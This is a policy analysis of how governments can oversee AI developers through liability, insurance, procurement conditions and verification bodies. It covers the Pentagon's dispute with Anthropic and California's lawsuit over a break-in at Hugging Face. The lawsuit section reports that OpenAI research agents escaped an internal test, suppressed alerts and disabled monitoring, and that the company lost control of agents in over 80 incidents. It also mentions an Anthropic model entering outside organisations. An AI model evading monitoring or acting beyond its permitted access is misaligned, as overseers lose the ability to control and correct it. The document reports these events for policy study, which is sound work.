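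Weil's larger argument is that strict liability gives companies a reason to look for new ways to prevent harm, including ones that no court or regulator has heard of. Nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI systems reliably safe, so a regulator can require only existing practices. Negligence law has the same weakness, because a company can usually satisfy a court by following established practice.

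Weil would keep liability at the centre but use other policies for the problems it handles poorly. Liability can't easily deal with election interference, because no particular person has a claim for damages. It also can't stop a foreign developer that ignores American judgments. And a company may be unable to protect its models from a hostile government's hackers, however much it would have to pay in damages.

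### Does liability discourage companies from looking for risks?

Weil was responding to a Lawfare article by Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung. By Weil's account, they gave tort law a supporting role, expecting it to fill gaps until governments introduced proper regulation. They doubted that tort law could handle very large harms or keep pace with the technology, and worried that strict liability would hold back useful innovation.

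Ramakrishnan's later article adds that liability may discourage companies from investigating dangers, an objection that matters especially to a government short of expertise. If a company tests its model and finds a danger, it can use the test to show that it was careful, but an injured person can use the same test to show that the model could cause the harm and that the company knew. Knowing about a danger can also expose the company to punitive damages. Its lawyers may therefore advise it not to look too closely, or not to write down what it finds.

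Liability has long given makers of chemicals and other dangerous products a reason not to investigate hazards, but regulators often require them to test anyway. Ramakrishnan sees no comparable requirement for AI, although society depends on developers to discover what their models can do. If liability leads developers to investigate less, the government loses its best source of information.

Even under strict liability, the riskier way to release a model can be legally safer for the developer. Suppose a developer can either run its model on its own servers, which keep records, or publish the weights for anyone to download. If a criminal uses a downloaded copy in a cyberattack, the victims will struggle to prove which model was involved. Under negligence, a court might at least hold the decision to publish the weights against the developer.

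Ramakrishnan also disputes Weil's claim that negligence law can't cover dangers nobody knows how to prevent. Weil argues that a court can't blame a company for failing to take a precaution that wasn't available. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing the model may itself be careless. Courts have said that a drug company can be negligent simply for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use. In the AI cases Ramakrishnan examined, every developer defended itself by saying it had taken reasonable precautions. None said that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent.

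Ramakrishnan and Weil also disagree about how to account for a model's benefits. Ramakrishnan worries that strict liability would make companies withhold models that help many people, such as one that defenders could use to find flaws in their own software. The developer would pay for every attack the model assisted but receive little of what the defenders saved. Weil would subsidize such benefits instead of excusing developers from paying for the harm.

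Weil expects a company facing liability to search for better safety measures, while Ramakrishnan fears it will avoid learning about the problem. Both can be right about different harms. If victims can trace the harm without the company's help, for example through a saved conversation, ignorance won't protect the company, so it may as well investigate. But if the best evidence would come from the company's own tests, ignorance is a good defence. A government can weaken that defence by requiring companies to monitor their models and keep records, so liability works better alongside the reporting duties than in place of them.

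Ramakrishnan suggests changing liability to encourage investigation. A company that lost a lawsuit would pay extra if it had failed to discover and disclose the harm, or had not hired competent independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, its directors could be personally liable for not hiring such evaluators. The company could also pay more if it had omitted a precaution that a comparable developer used and that would probably have prevented the disaster.

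A court without AI expertise could apply some of these rules fairly easily. It can find out whether a company hired an evaluator or whether a competitor had a particular safeguard, although it still has to decide whether the evaluator was competent and whether the safeguard would have helped. But Ramakrishnan doubts that these rules would be enough, and wants independent experts to have legal power to check developers before any harm occurs. In a 2024 newspaper article, Ramakrishnan wrote that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous abilities had not yet emerged. In the 2026 article, Ramakrishnan calls it increasingly untenable to rely mainly on penalties after the event.

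### What a court must still find out

Under liability, the government does not have to decide in advance how to build a safe model, but a court may have to consider much the same question after an injury. In a negligence case, the court must decide what care was reasonable, what the company did, and whether more care would have prevented the injury.

Courts judge whether a driver was careless without studying the driver's brain, and Ramakrishnan thinks they can do the same for a developer without understanding every number in its model. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the family of a teenager who died by suicide alleges that the company rushed out a chatbot over the objections of its safety staff. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly. A jury can learn a good deal about who is right from ordinary evidence such as emails, release schedules and test records.

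Causation is harder to prove. Suppose a chatbot gives someone harmful medical advice, and the developer had skipped a round of testing. The injured person must show that the missing tests would have revealed the problem and that the developer would then have fixed it or held the model back. Weil thinks this requirement will defeat many good claims. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax it when a company was clearly careless. In *Zuchowicz v. United States*, for example, the court held that if carelessness makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may conclude that the carelessness caused it.

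Injured people need expert witnesses, so the shortage of expertise affects them as well as governments. Many independent specialists used to work for the leading developers, and some may still own shares in them. Organisations that test models depend on the developers for access and may not want to testify against them.

Ramakrishnan proposes a "behavioural malfunction" doctrine. If a model does something plainly unacceptable, such as encouraging a user to commit suicide, that alone would be enough to put the case before a jury. The injured person would not need an expert to explain what the developer did wrong. The developer could still try to show that it had been careful, so the court might hear technical evidence, but most of it would come from the developer, which already has it.

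Another possibility is product liability, which makes a company pay for harm from a defective product, sometimes without proof of carelessness. A federal court in Florida treated a chatbot as a product in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* in 2025, but according to Ramakrishnan, no state court has clearly settled whether software in general is one. Product liability also applies only when a company sells or distributes something, so it would not cover harm from stolen model weights or from a model that escapes during an internal test, as OpenAI's did in July.

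| Rule | What the injured person must show | What the court must understand about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company was careless, and this caused the harm | Which precautions were reasonable and whether they would have worked |
| Negligence with a malfunction rule | The model plainly misbehaved and caused the harm | Less at first, but more if the company defends its precautions |
| Product liability | A defective product caused the harm | What counts as a defect, sometimes including whether a safer design was possible |
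| Strict liability | The company's model caused the harm | Mainly whether this model was responsible |

Strict liability therefore requires the least expertise from a court, though the court still has to determine which model caused the harm. This advantage disappears if the court also has to calculate the punitive damages Weil proposes, because estimating the chance of a catastrophe that did not happen is harder than judging whether a company took reasonable care.

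### Insurance and shared liability

Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance, with more cover for models that have more dangerous abilities. A developer could release a model only if an insurer agreed to cover it or the developer raised enough capital to cover the risk itself. The developer would start paying for the risk on release, and an insurer with its own money at stake would decide whether the safety case was convincing.

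Companies won't buy enough liability insurance voluntarily. Shavell gives the example of a person with $10,000 who could cause $100,000 in damage. Full insurance would mostly cover the $90,000 that the person could never have paid, so to that person it looks like a waste of money. This is the argument for making insurance compulsory.

Compulsory insurance reduces risk only if the insurer can see how careful its customer is and charge accordingly. With full cover for the $1 trillion disaster, a fair premium would be $1 billion a year without the precaution and $500 million with it, so the developer would spend $100 million on the precaution to get the discount. If the insurer can't tell whether the developer has taken the precaution, it charges the same either way, and the developer has even less reason to be careful than it would without insurance. Shavell notes that in such cases a government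 might do better to forbid liability insurance than to require it.

The amount of cover matters as much as the price. No insurer could pay a $1 trillion claim. With a $10 billion policy, the $50 billion developer and its insurer would together have $60 billion at stake. The precaution would then save them a combined $30 million, still far less than it costs. It would take a $150 billion policy to make the precaution worthwhile. Realistic amounts of insurance could therefore make developers more careful about ordinary accidents but do little about the largest ones.

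Insurers also need expertise. They can price car insurance because they have records of millions of accidents, but they have no such records for AI catastrophes. A single flaw in a popular model could also harm thousands of their customers at once. The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff draw on the history of cybersecurity, another field in which threats change quickly, to argue that liability and insurance can improve AI safety only to a limited extent. Compulsory insurance moves the job of judging developers from the government to insurers, who still have to learn how to do it.

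Another way to put more money at stake is to make developers share any damages that one of them can't pay. Imagine ten developers with $50 billion each. If one causes the $1 trillion disaster, it pays everything it has, and then the other nine do too. The $100 million precaution still saves the company that could buy it only $25 million, but it now saves each of the others $25 million as well, for a total of $250 million. The ten companies would gain by insisting on the precaution, even if they had to pay for it together.

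This gives competitors, who understand the technology, a task that officials can't do well. It works only if the companies cooperate. Shavell shows that when several parties share strict liability, they take the right amount of care if they act together but too little if each acts alone. AI developers would have to let their rivals inspect their safety practices, which could expose trade secrets and break competition law. A careful company might also object to being ruined by a careless one. Even if all ten paid everything they had, the victims would recover only half their losses.

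American nuclear power companies already share some costs in this way. Under the Price-Anderson Act, each plant's operator carries insurance, and all operators contribute if an accident costs more than that insurance covers. The Act also caps their total liability, so the public bears any costs above the cap. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung suggested the Act as a possible model for AI. Weil objects to the cap because regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody yet knows how to do this for advanced AI. Weil therefore argues that developers should bear as much of the largest risks as possible.

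### The law in Europe and the United States

The EU chose the simpler of two liability plans and dropped the other, the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission had proposed in 2022. The directive would have made it easier to sue for negligence by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

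The EU did pass a revised Product Liability Directive. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes companies pay for harm caused by defects, even without proof of negligence. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products put on the market after that date.

The directive also reduces what an injured person must know. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and will presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. It will also presume a defect if an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage, a rule close to Ramakrishnan's proposal. If a case is so technical that proof would be excessively difficult, the person may need to show only that a defect or a causal link was likely.

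But only individuals can claim, for death, injury, and damage to personal property or data, so Hugging Face could not use the directive to recover its losses from a break-in. A company can also escape liability by showing that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may remove this defence. The defence could be important for AI because developers are often surprised by what their systems do.

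According to Ramakrishnan, ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States. It generally covers physical injury and property damage, but often not financial or emotional harm. If an AI sales agent defrauded a customer because its developer had been careless, the customer might have no negligence claim against anyone. California has closed one possible loophole by barring companies from arguing in their defense that the AI acted autonomously.

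The penalties in California's SB 53 are fines for breaking the law's own rules, and they don't compensate anyone. The maximum is $1 million per violation regardless of the harm, which is too little to matter much to a developer deciding whether to spend $100 million on a precaution. State attorneys general have therefore turned to older and broader laws. In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the risks of ChatGPT. The Florida Attorney General's Office describes the suit as the first such case by a state (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026).

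### California's lawsuit over the break-in

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, four months after the attack on Hugging Face. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta's main claims are that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and that its conduct is a public nuisance, meaning that it interferes with rights the whole community shares.

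Neither claim requires the state to prove that the event was a critical safety incident, the question that had caused difficulty under SB 53. For the deception claim, a court can compare what OpenAI told the public with what it knew. According to the complaint, the company admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. A judge can understand that comparison without being able to test a model, though the two sides may disagree about what counts as losing control.

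The investigation also produced information that the reporting law had not. Bonta's office announced the investigation in September, subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September and filed the lawsuit less than seven weeks later. A subpoena lets officials demand records from a company they already suspect, whereas under SB 53 they mostly wait for the company to decide it has something to report.

The nuisance claim will probably require more technical judgement. California alleges that OpenAI's poor security practices made the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). To assess that, a court may have to decide what a competent developer would have expected its agents to do and which safeguards it would have used. OpenAI responds that the state has singled it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI,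 seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It also points to the technical reports it has published and the safeguards it has added since July.

Those reports may have made the lawsuit easier to bring, which is the effect Ramakrishnan warned about. Boone writes that the complaint cites OpenAI's own disclosure that agents had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring inside the company, and its finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other developers will notice that California used OpenAI's openness against it, but also that the state accuses the company of disclosing too little. What they conclude may depend on whether the court counts the published reports in OpenAI's favour.

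The fines could be small. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the total would be $400,000, but it could be far larger if the court counted a violation for every person who saw a misleading statement. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits it made from the alleged violations, but those profits would be hard to calculate for a research prototype that the company never sold.

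The court orders California is seeking may matter more than the money. If the state wins, a judge could require OpenAI to change how it develops and tests its models. Shavell treats such orders as a form of regulation, because whoever writes them has to know which precautions are worth taking. The judge could hear experts from both sides, or order the measures OpenAI has already announced, such as more isolated test environments and tighter limits on internet access. Ordering the announced measures would require much less expertise, but OpenAI would then have written its own standard, as it already does under SB 53.

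## What can governments require as buyers of AI?

Before signing a contract, a government buying AI can ask the developer to change its practices. It usually needs no new law for this, because a buyer may choose its own terms and a company that dislikes them can refuse to sell. A judge can order many of the same changes, but only after something has gone wrong and someone has sued.

### How purchase conditions work

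Officials can set conditions at several points in a purchase. An eligibility rule limits bidding to certain companies, such as those that have published a safety framework. A vendor certification is a signed statement by a company about its own practices. Contract clauses set duties for the life of the contract, such as handing over test results, keeping government data out of training or reporting incidents within three days. An audit right lets the buyer inspect the company's records. If the company breaks its promises, the buyer can end the contract and exclude the company from future ones.

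Licensing AI models demands more of officials than buying them does. A licensing agency decides whether anyone may use a model, so it has to consider every likely use and be ready to defend a refusal in court. A buyer only has to decide whether the model suits one job, and it can compare rival offers and make the sellers prove that their products work. A buyer that wrongly rejects a model also does less damage, since the company can still sell it to everyone else.

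Officials still need expertise to write the specification and to check what the company delivers. Suppose an agency wants an AI agent to process benefit claims, but worries that applicants will hide instructions to the agent in the documents they upload, known as prompt injection. A contract that only requires the agent to "resist prompt injection" gives the agency little to enforce. Someone has to choose which attacks to test and how many may succeed.

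Suppose a contract allows one in 1,000 attacks on an AI agent to succeed, and an official accepts the product after trying 300 attacks and seeing none succeed. An agent that fails five times as often as the contract allows would pass that test 22% of the time. To be 95% confident that the agent meets the standard, the official would need to try about 3,000 attacks with none succeeding, and repeat them whenever the company updated the model. Even then, the result would cover only the kinds of attack that had been tried.

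| Condition | What officials do | Where they need expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility rule | Check a document or a company record | Choosing a requirement that matters |
| Vendor certification | Collect a signed statement | Finding out whether it is true |
| Testing clause | Compare results with the contract | Choosing the tests and repeating them after updates |
| Incident-notice clause | Receive notices | Interpreting them, and noticing when one is missing |
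| Audit right | Inspect the company or send someone who can | The inspection itself |
| Exclusion | Turn down future bids | Little if a court has already ruled against the company; a lot if the buyer must judge it |

### California's order on AI vendors

*Executive Order N-5-26*, which Governor Newsom of California signed on 30 March 2026, gave the state's Department of General Services and Department of Technology 120 days to recommend new certifications for companies that want to sell to the state. Each company would "attest to and explain" its safeguards against three kinds of misuse or harm: illegal content such as child sexual abuse material, harmful bias in models, and violations of civil rights such as free speech, voting and protection from unlawful surveillance.

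A third body, the Government Operations Agency, had the same 120 days to recommend how the state could avoid contracts with companies that a court has found to have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties. Purchasing staff would need almost no technical judgement to apply this condition, because they could rely on the court's finding.

The deadline fell on 28 July, according to Baker Botts' *California Publishes Executive Order on AI* (2026). The order requires the agencies to send their recommendations to the governor but does not require publication. Neither department appears to have issued a final certification by early December. Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026) describes the order as "legally modest" because it asks for recommendations. Akin's *Executive Order N-5-26* adds that the order lacks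 the force of law and does not require agencies to re-examine existing contracts.

The order's list of topics omits the catastrophic risks that SB 53 was written to address, but the list is open-ended, so the departments could add them. The departments could also refuse to buy from a developer that has broken SB 53, so that a violator would lose sales to the state as well as face the law's small fines.

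A company can be held liable for a false certification even if nobody in the purchasing office can check it. Under the California False Claims Act, a company that knowingly deceives the state to get paid can owe three times the state's loss, plus penalties. An employee who exposes the fraud can receive a share of the money, and employees often know things that purchasing staff would never find out. But a company that certifies only that it "has a policy" on bias is telling the truth even if the policy is poor.

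Purchase conditions may also survive the federal campaign against state AI laws better than other rules. The December 2025 executive order against those laws proposed that Congress leave states free to decide how they buy and use AI. Cleary Gottlieb's *California Issues Executive Order on Procurement* (2026) still warns that opponents may challenge California's terms as "onerous" under federal policy.

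### Federal rules and a European template

Two memos from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set the general rules for federal agencies. The first, M-25-22 of April 2025, directed agencies to include certain terms in their AI contracts, according to *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026). Among other things, vendors may not train commercial models on non-public government data without the agency's consent, and agencies must avoid depending on a single vendor. The memo exempts national security systems.

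The second memo, M-26-04 of December 2025, carries out President Trump's order against what he called "woke AI". Agencies that buy language models must require them to be truthful and ideologically neutral, and must obtain basic documents such as the vendor's acceptable use policy and a summary of the model. Officials can easily check that the documents have arrived, but it is much harder to judge whether a model is ideologically neutral, and two administrations would probably disagree.

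The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can use, proposed a more detailed clause on 6 March 2026. Contracting officers would have had to include the draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in every contract for AI capabilities. It covered data use, intellectual property, system changes and performance standards, and would have overridden the seller's terms, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026).

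The draft also made contractors responsible for the AI companies that supply them. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document-analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have to certify that its AI supplier complied with the whole clause, although it uses the supplier's model under standard terms that it can't negotiate. The government would then have a commitment from a company that can't make its supplier comply, and possibly no commitment from the supplier itself.

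GSA published a less strict version on 17 June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that it would give vendors written notice and a chance to fix a breach before the government ends a contract for cause, and would let them withhold trade secrets from the required documents. The new version also replaced a flat ban on foreign AI components with a preference for American models. It was still a proposal, but in *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), Venable expects it to impose substantial duties on contractors if GSA adopts it.

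Public buyers in the European Union can use a voluntary set of model clauses for AI contracts. A group of procurement specialists supported by the European Commission published updated clauses in March 2025, with a full version for systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk and a lighter one for the rest. The clauses cover risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and audits. The legal wording is ready to use, but the buyer has to fill in the details, including what the system is for and how it should perform. For example, a town that buys software to sort welfare applications still has to work out how many wrong decisions it can accept.

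### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

At the start of 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the only frontier model the US Defense Department relied on for classified work. Anthropic's terms prohibited using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services (Defense One, 2026). The department pressed four leading developers to accept such terms (Axios, *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026).

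Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to agree. Anthropic refused on 26 February. In the *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but argued that AI could undermine democratic values in a few cases and that some uses were beyond what the technology could do safely.

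The next day, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump banned federal agencies from using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then called the company a supply chain risk and announced that no military contractor could do business with it, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). Hegseth made a formal determination on 3 March, and on 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to a later court ruling described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

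The department had used two laws, so Anthropic had to fight in two courts. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the designation made under Section 3252 of Title 10, a military purchasing law (NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*). She struck it down on 27 August, ruling that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. The department had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which Lin found inconsistent with "a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur" (Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). The Axios article predicted that the government would appeal.

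The department won in Washington. It had made its other designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which sends challenges directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court there. On 25 September, a three-judge panel upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that the court would probably agree to do so. Unless the full court reverses the ruling, the department may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work on them.

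### A safeguard as grounds for exclusion

The 2018 law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise manipulate a product to disrupt its use. The D.C. Circuit majority applied this definition, which seems aimed at hostile spies, to a company's openly stated limits. The judges noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that Anthropic and the department had disagreed over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation already under way abroad. The department was therefore unsure that Claude would work when needed.

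A military buyer has good reason to want a tool that won't refuse mid-operation, and many people would rather have an elected government than a company decide what the armed forces may do. But the ruling means that a safety restriction can count against the company that built it. The technology trade association CCIA objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that more kinds of conduct now qualify as a supply chain risk, and that contractors can't be sure where the limit lies. A developer that wants defence work therefore has a reason to build fewer restrictions or make them easy to switch off.

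GSA's March draft would have extended a similar rule to the civilian agencies. It gave the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing requests because of the vendor's own policies. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* reports that GSA dropped both provisions in June. If GSA had kept them, the federal government would have used its purchasing power to remove safeguards from models that California was hoping to make safer through its own purchasing.

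### Who had the leverage?

The Pentagon has one of the largest budgets in the world, but it could not make Anthropic change two clauses. Its 2025 contract with the company was worth at most $200 million, which is not much to a developer with billions in yearly revenue. Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic was a far bigger threat because the company could have lost other customers. Lin's ruling removed that threat. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the department can choose another supplier but can't order contractors to stop unrelated business with Anthropic.

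Replacing Claude was slow. In mid-March, the Pentagon's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month just to start moving away from the Anthropic products used in military operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The 180 days ran out on 2 September. Eight days later, Under Secretary Emil Michael said about 90% of classified work had already been moved (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). The department had stopped using Claude by early October, according to a BBC report in Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

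Michael told reporters that relying on one model had been a mistake, whatever happened with Anthropic. The department now uses several, which gives it more bargaining power over each supplier. A government could use that power equally well to seek stricter or looser safety terms.

Competition also lets a buyer play developers against each other. OpenAI announced a deal to replace Anthropic within hours of the ban. Scientific American reports that OpenAI first accepted the Pentagon's demand for flexibility, then hastily added limits on surveillance under pressure from its staff and the public. OpenAI says it had sought similar protections from the start. But it had to amend the agreement, and Sam Altman admitted that the rushed deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). If the Scientific American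 account is right, the limits in that contract came more from OpenAI's employees and customers than from the government.

### Can purchasing staff judge what they buy?

There is little evidence on whether purchasing staff can tell a good AI product from a bad one, and most of it concerns the conditions in which they work. In a survey for the UK National Audit Office's 2024 report *Use of artificial intelligence in government*, about 70% of the government bodies that replied described a lack of skills as a barrier to adopting AI. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office found in 2023 that the Defense Department had no department-wide guidance for buying AI. Neither office tested how well staff judge AI products, but staff without skills or guidance are unlikely to do it well.

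Nari Johnson and colleagues found another problem when they interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025). Some AI tools never go through the usual purchasing process, for instance because they cost too little to trigger it or arrive as a free trial. Requirements that a city adds to contracts during that process don't cover these tools.

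More disclosure from vendors would help only buyers who can evaluate it. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about regulators, and purchasing officers usually have less time than regulators to read a long system card.

Buyers also tend to judge AI models by what they can see. When Michael compared Claude's replacements, he said military users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better and found xAI's Grok far faster, according to Vincent. Popularity and speed matter in a tool people use every day, but they don't indicate whether a model would behave well without supervision, and a user may not notice a rare but serious fault for months.

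A small agency can draw on outside expertise by accepting another agency's test results or a private auditor's certificate. Sharing the work makes sense because many agencies buy the same few models, but one mistaken approval can then spread through the whole government.

### What a contract cannot reach

Purchase conditions bind only the companies that sell to the government, and often only the product it buys. Developers already supply the Pentagon with versions of their models tuned for military use, so a safeguard required by contract may never appear in the version the public uses. A company that releases its model's weights for anyone to download may have no government contract. Governments also need other laws, such as export controls, to keep dangerous technology from foreign buyers.

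An ordinary contract for ChatGPT would not have covered the research prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack. A government could write a broader clause requiring suppliers to monitor every internal test, and a developer might accept it to win a large enough contract. But purchasing officers would then be supervising experiments on products they had not bought, and they would need to understand those experiments to do it.

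These conditions also change quickly. The Biden administration issued its memo on buying AI, M-24-18, in September 2024, and the Trump administration replaced it with M-25-22 about six months later. GSA reversed two of its most important proposals between March and June 2026, under the same president. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and the next governor can withdraw the California order unilaterally.

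The same flexibility lets a government respond to a new danger in its next contract instead of waiting for the legislature. However, a developer may not spend years building an expensive safeguard for a customer whose demands could reverse after an election. Legislators could write the most important conditions into law to make them last, but they would have to decide in advance which ones those are.

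## Who checks developers' claims when the government cannot?

Compute figures, safety frameworks, incident reports and vendor certifications all come from the developers. Someone has to check them, but a government without AI experts may struggle even to find out which companies and models it has the right to ask about.

### Which companies and models does the law cover?

Regulators normally establish that a law covers a company, then demand information, compare it with the rules and punish any violation. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) shows how this sequence fails when a developer uses a model only inside the company. To establish that the law applies, officials need to know how much computing power went into training the model, what it can do and how the company uses it. But they have no right to demand those facts until they have established that it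 applies.

Officials can learn a good deal about a public model without the developer's help, because users report faults, researchers run tests and competitors complain. They don't get this information about a model used only inside the company. Kwon and Casper's clearest example of this problem is the federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 bill that would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and model weights. The department could not send a request to a company it didn't know about, and the bill's ban on non-compliant deployment would apply only once a model was released outside the company. A developer could therefore break the law for years with a powerful internal model unless an employee reported it.

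New York's RAISE Act requires large frontier developers to identify themselves by filing a statement with the state's AI office before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and to renew it every two years, according to Kwon and Casper. California has no such register, so its officials have to work out which companies SB 53 covers. Seven months after the law took effect, at the August hearing on the Hugging Face break-in, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Mission Local reports.

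California's lack of a register is probably not its biggest problem. Only a few companies train frontier models and earn more than $500 million a year, and most of them are well known. Officials have much more trouble finding out which models those companies run internally, and New York's register won't include that information either. Both states require regular summaries of the risks from internal use, but not the test results behind them. Both also expect a developer to review its risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines "extensively".

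### What checking takes at the EU's AI Office

The European Union has gone furthest in giving officials the power to check developers' claims themselves. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and order a developer to reduce a risk, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesperson said in September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases.

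Using these powers requires staff. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit that evaluates models has 36. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, cites a Commission official's slightly higher figure of 38 for this AI safety team, with another 34 people in the regulation and compliance team and 145 in the whole office. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told a member of the European Parliament that the safety unit had more than 40 staff, most with technical backgrounds.

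The unit is small on any of these counts, with roughly one person for each of the 33 models that Epoch AI had already identified above the EU's compute threshold by June 2025. The Commission has asked for 38 more posts in the AI Office, but these depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the group Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

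The office also draws on outside expertise from a panel of 60 independent experts and from Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who helps with testing as its lead scientific adviser. It has opened separate channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build products on other developers' models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). These channels give the office knowledge with little effort, since an engineer who works with a model every day may notice a violation that an official would miss.

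The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, each titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in Europe, did not find them simple and reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

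In October, Virkkunen disclosed that the EU AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor people's use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, links these requests to the Hugging Face break-in and to the three outside organizations that an Anthropic model had entered. The AI Office had first read the companies' voluntary disclosures and judged them insufficient. That judgement takes expertise, because a reader has to know what a complete account would contain.

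The AI Office avoided the problem that Kwon and Casper describe because both companies sell models in Europe and their public statements had shown officials what to ask about. Neither would be true of a company that used its best model only internally and had no publicly known accident.

Even here, lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to the incidents. Kwon and Casper explain that the Act can cover internal models, because it treats a model as on the market once the developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service for its own use. But the Act excludes research, testing and development before that point. OpenAI was running a test, so it could argue that the exclusion applies, while the Commission could reply that hundreds of working agents with internet access were more than a test.

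### How a government borrows expertise

An independent verification organisation is a private body that a government approves to assess AI developers or their models. The economist and legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea as "regulatory markets". Under this approach, the government sets safety outcomes, and licensed private regulators compete to check whether companies achieve them. The nonprofit Fathom turned a similar proposal by the policy writer Dean Ball into model legislation.

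California has passed the most detailed state law on how to choose such organisations. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements and criteria. An applicant must show that it is competent and describe the tests and methods it plans to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant has enough technical staff, how it handles conflicts of interest and whether the companies it assesses control it. Officials must be able to recognise good tests for AI models, though they don't have to invent them. To help them, the law requires working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

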